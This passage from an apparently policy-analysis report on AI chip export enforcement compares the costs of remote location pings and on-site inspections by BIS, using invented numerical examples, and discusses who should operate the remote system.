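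The number of scenarios is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. A model with seven uncertain inputs and ten possible values for each has 10 million combinations. Using 20 values for each would give 1.28 billion, without adding any evidence about smugglers or inspectors. And if visits had been cheaper in 1 percent of the scenarios, that would not have meant a 1 percent chance that they are cheaper, unless the researchers had weighted each scenario by how likely it was.

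A unanimous result means that no combination of inputs within the chosen ranges reverses the ranking. To overturn it, critics would have to show that a realistic value, such as a higher server price or a lower detection rate, lies outside those ranges, or that the model leaves something out. All the scenarios share the same structure, so a mistake in that structure would affect every one of them.

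Uncertainty about how many chips are smuggled usually doesn't change which method is cheaper per diverted chip found, because it affects both methods about equally. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025. If a program detects a fixed share of diverted chips, its cost per diverted chip found could vary more than fivefold across that range.

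### When visits would be cheaper

The ranking depends more on how well inspectors choose sites and how many diverted chips the remote check finds. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 sites each divert 1,000 chips in a year, or 200,000 in all. The remote system costs $5 million a year. A visit costs $10,000 and has an 80 percent chance of exposing a diversion if there is one.

| Share of visits that go to a diverting site | Cost per diverted chip found by visits | Share of diverted chips the remote check must find to match |
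|---|---|---|
| 2% | $625 | 4% |
| 10% | $125 | 20% |
| 20% | $62.50 | 40% |

Visits can cost less per diverted chip found than remote checks when inspectors have good leads, but when leads are poor, almost any remote check that works at all is cheaper. The Russia and Belarus checks fall between these cases, since 38 of 676 revealed a violation. If visits to AI chip buyers found violations at the same rate, they would cost about $180 per diverted chip found, and the remote check would have to find about 14 percent of the diverted chips to match that cost.

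Remote checks can easily find diverted chips if smugglers let them reply, but smugglers have no reason to. In the earlier example, 95 percent of diverted chips stayed silent, so suspicious replies could expose at most the other 5 percent. The cost comparison therefore depends on whether a silent chip counts as found. If it does, the remote check finds nearly every diverted chip, but it also flags chips that were never diverted and are still in crates, and telling the two apart costs money. If it doesn't, visits with average leads are cheaper in this example.

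CSET's result is easiest to explain if its model gives remote checks some credit for chips that don't respond, or if the inspectors in the model never have very good leads. Either assumption would be reasonable when comparing two ways to generate leads. But neither settles whether remote checks should fully replace inspections, and CSET does not recommend that they do.

The one-month limit makes the remote check less cost-effective. Its low running cost pays off over years of repeated pings, but checking only the first month requires the same landmarks and software for just a few replies. If a regulator judged both methods on that month alone, the remote system's fixed costs would be spread over only the chips that came online in time.

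### Two combined designs

Avellar proposes using the methods in layers, starting with pings. An anomaly would trigger a video call or an on-site inspection. BIS, the exporter or an accredited outside auditor could carry out each layer, so the government would not need a large increase in staff. Avellar also notes that the same tools could later help monitor international agreements on AI. If governments also used the landmarks for that purpose, export enforcement would not have to fund them alone.

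The remote-first system that CSET recommends is more centralized and has no video layer. During the trial period, companies could choose their own method, so Nvidia, AMD and others might each pay for their own landmarks in Singapore. That duplication would be wasteful, but BIS would learn what a working system costs before making anything compulsory.

In either design, the pings save money mainly by helping BIS choose which sites to visit. That saving disappears if BIS has nobody to send, or if so many compliant sites trigger alarms that a flag is only weak evidence of smuggling.

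### Who should run the remote system

Running the system means operating the servers, keeping a list of where each chip should be, and telling BIS when a chip's location doesn't match the list. Different organizations could do these jobs. The 2024 IAPS report did not specify who should do them, but named chip makers and agencies such as BIS as candidates.

BIS has no sales to protect and can act on what it learns. But it is short of money and works with outdated technology, and it would have to run a network around the clock in dozens of countries. Some foreign buyers would also object to regular contact between their servers and the US government.

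Chip makers could run the remote checks themselves, since they know the serial numbers they shipped and write the firmware. Nvidia already runs Fleet Intelligence this way. But chip makers have a conflict of interest, and separate systems would duplicate fixed costs. If Nvidia and AMD each needed 200 landmarks at $25,000 a year, their two networks would cost $10 million a year, while a shared network of 200 would cost $5 million.

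The independent operator that CSET recommends would run the servers, while BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party could keep the list and report misplaced chips. Splitting the jobs makes sense because the operator could send its results to BIS and the seller at the same time, which would stop insiders at the seller from suppressing an alarm.

If chip makers chose and paid the third-party operator, and could replace it, the operator would have much the same incentive as an auditor hired by an exporter. BIS could avoid this by collecting a fixed fee on each exported chip and paying the operator itself. At a million chips a year, a $12.50 fee would cover even the $12.5 million network. BIS would probably need new legal authority to charge the fee.

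The operator would also hold a map of the world's exported AI chips, which would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. Certification would have to cover the operator's security, and outside testers would have to try regularly to break in. A badly protected landmark could also corrupt the results. According to the 2024 IAPS report, an attacker could shift a chip's estimated position by manipulating a third of the landmarks used.

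### A thousand sites

An invented example shows how much work the remote check could save. BIS has to cover 1,000 sites, and 20 of them have diverted chips. The remote check flags 16 of the 20 because they reply suspiciously or not at all. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 honest sites, or 49. Inspectors then visit the 65 flagged sites instead of all 1,000. For now, we assume that a visit always gives the right answer.

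| Approach | Visits | Diverting sites confirmed | Honest sites visited | Cost of visits at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit every site | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | $10 million |
| Visit 65 sites at random | 65 | 1.3 on average | about 64 | $650,000 |
| Remote checks only | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Remote checks, then visits | 65 | 16 | 49 | $650,000 |

If BIS visits the 65 sites flagged by remote checks, 16 of them, about a quarter, will have diverted chips, compared with 2 percent of sites visited at random. This approach misses four other diverting sites. With remote checks alone, BIS couldn't tell which 16 of the 65 flagged sites had diverted chips.

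The combination is also cheaper than visiting every site if the remote network costs less than $7.35 million. Visiting every site costs $500,000 per diverting site found, while the combination costs about $197,000 with a $2.5 million network and about $822,000 with a $12.5 million network. For 1,000 sites, one round of visits could therefore be the better buy if landmarks turn out to be expensive.

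The remote system costs less per site as the number of sites grows, since the same landmarks serve all of them. Visiting 10,000 sites would cost $100 million. Combining remote checks with visits would cost $19 million even with the expensive network, or about $119,000 per diverting site found. BIS also needs more than money to make the visits. A thousand visits would equal two-thirds of all the end-use checks it recorded in a typical recent year, and those covered every kind of controlled product.

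Real visits sometimes fail to expose a diversion, as the dummy servers suggest. If each visit has an 80 percent chance of exposing one, combining remote checks with visits finds about 13 diverting sites, while visiting every site finds 16. The chance could be lower at flagged sites, because an owner who knows that the chips have stopped replying will expect a visit.

The largest cost of a false alarm may fall on the flagged owner. Suppose BIS holds back a delivery of 100 servers, worth $40 million, until an inspector has visited. At a 10 percent annual cost of capital, each week's delay costs about $77,000, several times the cost of the visit. The same one-week delay at all 49 honest sites would cost about $3.8 million. BIS should therefore usually let deliveries continue while someone investigates the alarm, and visit the largest flagged buyers first.

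### The same example after one month

A false alarm rate of 5 percent is optimistic for a check in the first month. In the earlier invented figures, 40 percent of chips at honest sites were still silent at that point, and only 5 percent were silent after six months. If 40 percent of honest sites are silent and BIS treats silence as a flag, it has to visit 392 honest sites along with the 16 diverting ones. The 408 visits cost about $4.1 million, and fewer than one in 25 is to a diverting site.

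Avellar's video layer is most useful here. Suppose each call costs $500, and the calls clear 90 percent of the honest sites but also wrongly clear four of the 16 diverting ones, whose owners stage the scene. Inspectors then visit the remaining 51 sites, 12 of which are diverting chips. The calls and visits together cost about $714,000, a saving of nearly $3.4 million, but eight diverting sites go undetected instead of four.

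The loss need not be permanent if BIS keeps the case open after the video call and sets a date for the next check. Convincing crates explain only temporarily why the chips aren't responding, so the buyer should still have to connect the chips or show them again later. If the four staged sites still aren't responding after six months, they will stand out much more. However, the smuggler still gains several months, which may be all a shell company needs.

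### What random visits would add

In the version with 65 flags, 935 sites are not flagged, and four of them have diverted chips. BIS could visit some of the unflagged sites at random.

| Random visits | Chance of finding at least one of the four | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | $500,000 |
| 100 | 36% | $1 million |
| 150 | about 50% | $1.5 million |
| 493 | 95% | $4.9 million |

Random visits are poor value for finding smugglers. Finding one diverting site takes about 234 random visits and costs $2.3 million, compared with about four visits and $41,000 among the flagged sites.

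BIS still has good reason to make some random visits. A smuggler who has copied a chip's key and can answer every ping correctly will never raise a flag, so without random visits they would face no risk of inspection. Fifty visits a year give each unflagged site about a 5 percent chance of being inspected. That may be enough to worry a company with a legitimate business to lose, but probably not a shell company that expects to close within months.

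Random visits also test the remote check. If BIS visits only flagged sites, it can learn how many alarms were false but not how many diversions the pings missed. If 50 random visits found no diversion, more than 50 of the 935 sites could still be diverting chips. If 250 random visits to different sites found none, the plausible maximum would fall to about ten. At 50 visits a year, that would take five years, and smugglers would change their methods in that time, so BIS would do better to make more of these visits in the system's first year or two.

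It could also weight the selection toward sites where diversion is more likely, without disclosing the weighting. Suppose a quarter of the 935 unflagged sites belong to companies less than two years old, and three of the four hidden diverting sites are among them. Fifty random visits within that group would have about a 52 percent chance of finding at least one diverting site, compared with 20 percent for 50 random visits across all 935.
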